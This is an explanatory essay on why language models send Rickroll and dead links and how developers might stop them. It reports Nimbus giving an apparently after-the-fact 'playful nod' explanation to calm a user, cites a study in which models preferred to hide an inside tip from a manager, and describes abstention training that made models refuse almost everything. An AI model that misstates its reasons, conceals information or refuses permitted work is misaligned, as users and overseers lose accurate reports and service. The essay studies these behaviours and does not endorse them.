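Programmers don't always use the Rickroll as a test video. The tests for yt-dlp, the video downloader, use the ID `BaW_jenozKc`, and *youtube_test.go*, a test file in the source archive of the Linux distribution Debian, uses `HLrqNhgdiC0`. Yet when a blogger asked Llama 3.1 8B for a yt-dlp command, the model used the Rickroll link. If the model was imitating anyone, it was imitating programmers in general, or people who write about yt-dlp, rather than copying the program's own tests.

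Recent manuals are also weaker evidence than WebKit's tests, because a language model may have written them. Contentstack's page, for example, has no date, so it could be recent. If a model chose its sample ID, the page is an example of what models do, and later models trained on it may learn to do the same.

### Nimbus and the cat video

Outlier's Nimbus seems to be the only model on record that sent the Rickroll and then claimed to have meant it. In September 2025, an employee finishing the company's newsletter asked Nimbus, then a pre-release model, to "include a cat video or something". Nimbus wrote a short item with a cheerful heading and a link. According to Outlier, the employee clicked the link only as an afterthought and found that it led to the Rickroll.

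The employee then asked, "Are you aware that you rickrolled me?" Nimbus agreed that it had and said the link was "meant as a playful nod to internet culture". It apologized for the surprise and offered a real cat video.

The employee asked a leading question that gave the link's destination and described the link as a prank, so Nimbus could have given the same answer without recognizing the video ID. The employee's first idea, "Did you mean to do that?", would have been better because it doesn't assume the link was intentional.

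The employee could also read Nimbus's reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they reply. Outlier describes it as a "sterile, four step plan for managing the situation", with no sign of mischief. If this is accurate, the trace was a plan to calm an annoyed user, and the "playful nod" may have served the same purpose.

But that trace came after the link and before the apology. It could show how Nimbus handled a complaint, but it is weak evidence of why Nimbus had chosen the video. A trace from before the first reply would be much better evidence, but Outlier doesn't describe one.

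Outlier then gave the same prompt to Nimbus and GPT-5 side by side. According to Outlier's summary of what it calls Nimbus's "internal logs", Nimbus tried to fetch its earlier link, found that it didn't match the request, and became confident that it had sent the "Keyboard Cat" link instead. This weakens the claim that the model was joking, since a prankster would normally remember which link was the prank. However, it is unclear whether the two answers came from the same conversation.

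The summary also mentions a "confidence check" and an "internal audit", which may be the employee's interpretations. Even if Nimbus wrote those words, a model can write that it is checking something without checking it. Outlier says GPT-5 understood the prank because of its training on internet culture, but a model can understand a prank that somebody points out without having planned it.

All of this comes from a light-hearted company blog post that encourages readers to try Outlier's tool. Nobody outside the company can check its interpretation of the trace. The link and the apology are believable, but the account of what happened inside Nimbus is much less reliable.

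### Can a model explain why it wrote something?

Nimbus gave its reason after the link and the complaint were already in the conversation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces such an explanation in a separate, later computation that takes the earlier answer as input. That computation may never use whatever led to the answer, and it can construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. A denial from Nimbus would have been weak evidence too, because an explanation that leaves out a cause doesn't show that the cause had no effect.

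Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. He told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. Yet when he asked the models what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options.

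When Shkolnikov instead stated the secret choice in the prompt, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. In another version, he let a model name an option and left its answer in the conversation. The model then stuck to that option about 99 percent of the time and justified it in its explanations. So a model can give a reason for a "secret choice" that it didn't make until somebody asked.

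Nimbus's case is a little different because the video ID was already in the conversation. Only the motive resembles the secret choice, since nothing in Outlier's account suggests that a "playful nod" had come up before the employee complained.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This is probably too strong. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident.

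Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence. Claude became more likely to accept the word as its own, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern only after the forced reply had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its internal activity from before the word appeared, not just on the text of the conversation.

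The result gives some weight to a model's claim that it meant something, but Claude's claim in the experiment was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A Rickroll could produce the same mistake. If a model has some internal activity related to the song just before it writes the memorized ID, it might accept the link as intended when somebody later asks about it, although it never planned a prank. Lindsey also calls this ability "highly unreliable". In another of his tests, the best models noticed an added concept only about 20 percent of the time.

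An explanation can also sound insightful without reflecting any earlier insight by the model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three students' exam answers with the writers' ages and sexes. DeepSeek V4 got 23 percent right, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, and reported an average confidence of 88 percent. After Lee revealed the correct labels, the model mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That diagnosis may well be correct, but the model offered it only after it had the answers. The study used only three short texts, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it happens.

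Explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models predicted how others would behave, with and without seeing the others' explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested and corrected about a third of the mistakes for the best ones.

If Nimbus links to the Rickroll as a joke, it should do so more often in light-hearted conversations than in serious ones. A single link in one newsletter isn't enough to show whether it does.

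### What would tell the explanations apart?

An experimenter could give a model the same request in a joking tone and a serious one, and compare the probability of the Rickroll's ID after `watch?v=`. This probability is better evidence than a single reply, because a reply can be an unlikely result of random sampling. Shkolnikov found that sampling sometimes produced a false answer even when the model had given the true one a higher probability, and the same might have happened with Nimbus's link.

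Another method is to change the model's tone by altering its internal activity. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes a pattern of activity for humour in Llama-2-chat that researchers could strengthen or weaken. When they strengthened it and asked about the speed of an unladen swallow, a Monty Python joke, the model added "\*wink wink\*" to its answer. But with the pattern strengthened, the model also said that the first heat engine was invented by a "CYRUS JONES", who was apparently made up. Strengthening the pattern might therefore lead to more invented links of every kind, so the experimenter would have to check whether the Rickroll became more common relative to dead links.

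If playfulness made the Rickroll more likely, that would be evidence against plain recall, but it would fit both imitation and a deliberate joke. An experimenter could distinguish those two by stating in the prompt that the reader knows the video's ID by heart. A prank works only on someone who doesn't see it coming, so a model that was joking should then send fewer Rickrolls.

Models can respond to what another person knows. Shkolnikov had them play a trader who had used an inside tip and was reporting to a manager. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. So a model might conceivably take a reader's likely surprise into account, although nobody seems to have tested this with a Rickroll.

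Even this test wouldn't be perfect, because people also avoid Rickrolling those who would notice, and a model could have learned that from them. Shkolnikov similarly argues that a strategy that works by misleading the reader may come from the training text, and his experiments couldn't establish that any model had developed one on its own.

A simpler test is to ask the model, in a new conversation, which video the ID belongs to. If it consistently fails, it can't have been joking when it wrote the link. Qwen 2.5's incorrect explanation of what was wrong with the link is only weak evidence that some models write the ID without recognizing it, since it is a single answer. Larger models would probably pass, given how often people mention the ID and the prank together. Passing wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations, since a model may recognize the ID only after it appears in the text.

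The most direct evidence would come from inside the model, before it writes the link. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. These concepts make up the model's J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude uses its J-space for deliberate reasoning but not for recalling simple facts, and can hold a normal conversation without it.

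If a model were planning a prank, "prank" or "Rickroll" might appear in its J-space before it wrote the ID. "Rick Astley" would be weaker evidence, because the name could also appear if the model were only recalling the ID. Researchers could look for these concepts without access to Claude, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

Finding the concept of a prank in the model would not show that it was joking, because the concept might have no influence on the link. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify the main concepts in a model's explanation and test whether they affected its answer. For Nimbus, the concept would be the "playful nod". If researchers suppressed it and the model wrote the Rickroll just as often, the joke was probably not the reason for the link.

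## What stops a model from sending the Rickroll?

Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, added a line to the system prompt that all the company's agents receive. He described it to TechCrunch as "don't Rickroll people", in remarks that Futurism quotes. The line took almost no effort to add and may well have worked, but it targets only one of the wrong addresses a model can write.

Nobody seems to have published a count of Rickrolls from Lindy's agents before and after the change. A count might not settle much, because Crivello recalled only four or five cases, so a few months without one could easily be luck. Lindy has also made real video tutorials since then, and it moved its users to a redesigned product at around the same time. Either of these could have reduced the number of Rickrolls even without the new line.

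### Telling the model not to

If a model associates the Rickroll's ID with the word "Rickroll", the line Lindy added to its prompt can make the ID less likely after `watch?v=`. The line probably wouldn't help with a small model that writes the ID but lacks that association.

Even if the line works perfectly, the probability the model gave to the Rickroll has to go to other outputs. In the worked example, about five customers in 100 got the Rickroll and the rest got dead links. If the line removes the Rickroll and changes nothing else, all 100 get dead links. That is less embarrassing for the company, but it doesn't help the customers, and the staff are less likely to hear about the problem. The line might also make the model more careful about promising a video, which would be an improvement, but nobody has checked.

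Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, obeys this kind of instruction. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each had one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is", and measured the probability of that answer. Rana then told the model not to use the word and sampled 16 replies to each prompt. The word still appeared in 5 percent of replies when its original probability was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when it was 80 percent or more.

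The instruction made a large difference to the likely words, although it often failed, and almost no difference on average to the unlikely ones. In 942 of the 1,004 prompts in the lowest group, the model avoided the word when it always took the most likely token, but the word's probability fell by only 2 percentage points on average because it was already low. In the other 62, the instruction raised the probability by an average of 41 points, presumably because the prompt now contained the word. Averaged over the whole group, the word became very slightly more likely.

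An instruction against the Rickroll might therefore achieve little if the Rickroll has a 5 percent chance, as in the worked example. It would help more with a model that usually sends it. The comparison is loose, because Rana's instructions quoted the forbidden word, while Lindy's line names the prank and not the ID. An email is also much longer than one word.

Researchers disagree about how often such instructions backfire. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it, especially if distracting text follows the instruction. Lindy's system prompt is more than 4,000 tokens long, so it has plenty of other text that could act as a distraction. But *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity and finds no consistent rebound. A forbidden concept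 left a clear trace in that activity, but a weaker one than a concept the prompt simply mentioned.

Rana suggests forbidding a category instead of naming the word, though the paper doesn't test this. For links, that might mean telling the agent never to send an address that isn't in its documents. This rule doesn't mention the Rickroll, and it also covers dead links.

### Turning the mistake into a test

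On Latent Space, the co-host Alessio asked how anyone could think of testing for Rickrolls in advance. Crivello replied that Lindy's staff can turn any past conversation into a test with one click. If the agent handled it badly, they edit the conversation slightly, presumably to show what the agent should have done. Programmers call this a regression test, because it checks that an old bug hasn't come back. Crivello didn't say whether Lindy had made one from the Rickroll email. He also complained that Lindy's in-house testing tool "breaks all the time".

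A test like this needs many runs, because a model's replies vary. If an agent sends the Rickroll in 5 percent of its replies to a certain request, a single run will pass 95 percent of the time even without a fix. You need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching the problem, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05.

A test that only checks that the reply doesn't contain `dQw4w9WgXcQ` will accept a dead link. A better test for Lindy's case would require a reply with no video link, because the company had no video. Even that test would only cover requests similar to the one that went wrong. An agent that has learned to admit there are no tutorials might still invent a link to a webinar.

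### Checking the link before it goes out

Rao and colleagues, whose audit found invented addresses in the answers of ten AI systems, also released urlhealth, a link checker written in 83 lines of code. It requests each page and classifies the address as live, dead but present in the Wayback Machine, probably hallucinated, or unknown. The unknown group includes pages that block automated visitors.

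Three models with a link-checking tool answered 435 expert questions with citations. They could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again.

| Model | Failed links without urlhealth | Failed links with urlhealth | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

Part of these large reductions may come from counting different links. In the main audit, the researchers took GPT-5.1's links from its search tool's data, and these averaged 46 per question. With urlhealth, the model averaged 11, all of which it had proposed itself. If the "before" figures come from the search data, the comparison mixes the quality of the search results with the effect of urlhealth. Between 10 and 20 percent of the links were also classed as unknown, though only 11 percent of a sample of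 unknown links from the main audit proved dead on closer inspection.

A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary run, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers failed.

None of this would stop a Rickroll, because urlhealth, like the audits, accepts any page that loads. That includes Astley's video and, usually, YouTube's page for a video that doesn't exist. The tool is therefore of little use for checking YouTube links.

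A useful check has to identify the video. A program can extract the ID from the address, get the video's title from YouTube, and compare it with the email's description. "Never Gonna Give You Up" has nothing in common with "a comprehensive video tutorial", so even a crude comparison would catch the mistake. It would also catch the TED talk that GPT-4o presented as an "oddly satisfying" montage. The program would also reject a made-up ID, because it has no title.

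Comparing titles may not catch a video that is nearly right, such as a tutorial for an old version of the product or for a competitor with a similar name. It may also miss copies of Astley's video that some people upload under misleading titles to fool anyone who reads the title first. To catch these videos, the program would need the transcript, or another model to judge the content, as in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit of Gemini's video citations. Using another model costs more, and that model also makes mistakes.

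A company that only cares about the official Rickroll could block any outgoing message that contains the video's 11-character ID. A program that searches for the ID is more reliable than a line in the system prompt because it never misses a match. But it would also block the link for someone who had asked for the song, whereas a title check would let it through. If the program has the model try again after blocking a message, the next attempt may well contain a dead link.

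A person can do the checking instead. Crivello described a setting that makes an agent ask for approval before a step such as sending an email. The user can approve, reject or edit the draft. Lindy was also building a way to save these edits and show them to the agent as examples in later tasks. In the tutorial email, though, the link text hid the address, so someone who approved the draft without clicking the link would have sent the Rickroll anyway.

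### Allowing only links the model has been given

A developer can limit which links the model can send, rather than checking each link after the model has written it. Rao and colleagues propose allowing only links to pages that the system has visited. They point out that WebGPT, an early OpenAI research system, collected its references from pages it had opened, so it couldn't invent any. They suspect that OpenAI's later research agent invented relatively few links for a similar reason, but they couldn't confirm this from outside the company.

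The simplest safeguard is a filter that lists every address in the system prompt, the user's message and the search results, then deletes any link in the reply that isn't on the list. This can leave "here's a link to a video tutorial" with nothing after it, so the program should also have the model rewrite the sentence.

A stricter version acts while the model is writing. At each step, the program blocks any token that would lead to an unlisted address by setting its probability to zero. Suppose the list contains two YouTube videos, whose IDs begin with `k` and `R`. After `watch?v=`, the model can write only `k` or `R`, even if it had given `dQw` a much higher probability, so it can't produce the Rickroll or a dead link.

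But this restriction can replace an invented link with an irrelevant one. If the model has already written that it will link to a tutorial, it has to pick one of the two videos even if neither is a tutorial. The restriction therefore needs to apply before the model introduces the link, or the model needs a way to leave the link out.

The search that produces the list can also return pages that have since disappeared, or a page that contains a Rickroll. Even when the list is good, the model can choose badly from it. Rao and colleagues cite research by Wallat and colleagues (2024), in which up to 57 percent of citations in answers based on retrieved documents were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model had answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match.

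Giving a model a search tool without restricting its links is less reliable. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) examines models that put the addresses of scam sites into code. The researchers turned on search and told the models to check whether their links were safe. This substantially reduced malicious links, but some models used a scam address even though the search had found nothing about it. Others found relevant evidence but did not act on it. Dangerous links are a different problem from wrong ones, but a model could similarly search for a tutorial, find nothing, and still give a link.

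### Supplying the link, or the fact that there is none

When the right address is in the conversation, the model only has to copy it. Lindy now has tutorials, so its agent can copy their addresses, provided it always consults the company's documents before replying. Copying is much easier than recalling an opaque identifier, though Mishra's unwanted transcript suggests it may sometimes fail.

In August 2024, Lindy had no link to supply, but it could have told the agent so:

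```
We have no video tutorials. If a customer asks for one, say so and offer the written guide.
```

This made-up instruction goes further than "don't Rickroll people" because it gives the model something correct to write instead of promising a video.

Developers can't count on a model to work this out for itself. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test of 17 models on 270 programming requests, many of which involved things that don't exist. Twelve requests concerned made-up packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, and ten of those fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. A missing package closely resembles a missing tutorial, because both requests sound reasonable and only someone who knows the full list can tell that the thing isn't on it.

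A company can't list everything it doesn't have. If it tells its support agent that there are no video tutorials, customers may still ask for webinars, podcasts or recorded demos. It is more practical to give the agent a complete list of the company's links and state that there are no others. This doesn't work for a general chatbot, because nobody can give it a complete list of the world's videos. People using a coding assistant can ask it to write a placeholder such as `VIDEO_ID` wherever a real ID will go later.

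### Removing the ID from the model

Developers could also try to keep a model from memorizing the Rickroll's ID. The best-tested way to reduce memorization is to remove duplicates from the training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on the original text produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on text without exact repeats and near-duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites research which found that each near-duplicate adds about 80% as much memorization as an exact copy.

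The standard method misses strings as short as a video ID, though, and *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) points out the same gap for email addresses. A developer could write a rule that keeps each video ID on, say, ten pages and deletes it from the others. The Rickroll would lose its advantage, but the model would also fail to memorize most of the other IDs it now reproduces, so it would presumably write more dead links, including for people who wanted to hear the song.

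*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers tried to prevent memorization during training. Their method skips some tokens when it adjusts the model's weights, so that the model doesn't learn to complete a passage exactly. It chooses these tokens by a fixed rule based on the preceding text, so it skips the same ones in every exact copy of a passage. But if the preceding text changes, it skips different tokens, and the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. The Rickroll's ID follows different text in nearly every post, so this method probably wouldn't stop a model from memorizing it. When the developers tested the model on 10,672 passages from books, it closely reproduced only 22, but all of these came from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear many times in the training text.

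Unlearning, which means removing something from a model after training, seems better suited to a single string. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) notes that existing methods require developers to specify what to remove, and typically make the model less useful. The Rickroll's 11-character video ID is easy to specify, and there is some reason to hope that removing it would do little harm. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on simple children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second experiment, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. In both experiments, they then tried to find and switch off the parts of each network that stored the repeated text. Removing the random strings damaged the models' general ability less than removing ordinary stories did, probably because a model stores ordinary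 text in the same places as its knowledge of the language.

A video ID is more like those random strings than like a story. But the models in the experiment learned from only about 16 million tokens, and each random string always appeared with the same story, whereas the Rickroll's ID appears in many different contexts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and that the side effects are hard to predict.

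Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is writing. To find the places where a model is reciting, they compare it with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same text:

$$\omega_t=\log p_{\text{model}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $x_t$. Both models would give `watch?v=` a high probability, so its score would be close to zero. If the main model gave the next piece of the Rickroll's ID a probability of 99 percent and the reference model gave it 0.1 percent, the score would be about 6.9. The researchers use these scores to learn to recognize recitation in the main model's internal activity. After that they no longer need the reference model, and they change the activity only when it passes a threshold.

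Across four benchmarks, this method suppressed memorized passages about as well as strong existing methods and needed 10 to 100 times less computation than methods that retrain the model. Nobody seems to have tried it on video IDs. It would have trouble distinguishing a Rickroll from a correct link, because the model reproduces a memorized ID in both cases.

All of these methods have the same weakness as Lindy's line in the system prompt. A model that can no longer produce the Rickroll's ID but still offers a video will give some other link instead.

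### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can instead train a model to admit that it has no link, which would prevent dead links as well as Rickrolls. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the usual scoring gives no credit for abstaining. The obvious remedy is to give some credit, but it is hard to decide how much.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one earned nothing. When they also gave 0.05 points for abstaining, the model abstained 99.9 percent of the time and answered no questions correctly.

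*KARL* (2026) explains how this collapse can happen. In this form of training, the model responds to each question several times, and the training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so even a small reward for abstaining puts the abstentions above average. Once the model abstains every time, all the responses in a group score the same, so none is reinforced.

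Zhang, Fan and their co-authors got better results by first training the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, then making the reward depend on the question. They estimated the model's chance $p$ of answering each question correctly, and set the basic reward for abstaining at

$$r=1-p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. They also adjusted the reward during training if the model abstained more or less often than expected. With $\gamma=0.2$, their best setting, abstaining on a question that the model gets right half the time earns about 0.13 points, while guessing earns 0.5 on average. If the model gets the question right only 5 percent of the time, abstaining earns 0.45 and guessing 0.05. The two are equal at a chance of about one in four. The method treats any chance below 5 percent as 5 percent, so a request for a nonexistent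 tutorial would fall clearly on the side of abstaining.

With this reward, the model abstained on 19 percent of the questions. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9 to 66.2 percent, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. The model therefore gave slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, but it was still far from reliable, since about a third of its answers were wrong.

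The same researchers also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training, which is closer to Lindy's situation, but the results were erratic. When 30 percent of the training questions had no answer, a model without the preliminary training abstained on 52 percent of the test questions, while a model with it abstained on less than 2 percent. Simply showing a model many requests for nonexistent videos may therefore teach it to refuse too often, or teach it almost nothing.

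Another experiment suggests that links could be a difficult case. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice medical questions. A reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" reduced its wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but it then abstained on 41 percent of the questions. A Granite model given the same reward abstained on everything. On open-ended questions the method didn't reduce wrong answers, because the models rarely wrote "I don't know" and the training therefore had few abstentions to reward. A request for a link is open-ended, and a model that nearly always begins with "Absolutely" would have the same problem. Developers might first have to give it examples of replying that there is no video.

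They would also need a reliable way to score the links. If the scoring program gave a point to any address that loaded, the Rickroll would get the point every time, and training would make the model send it more often.
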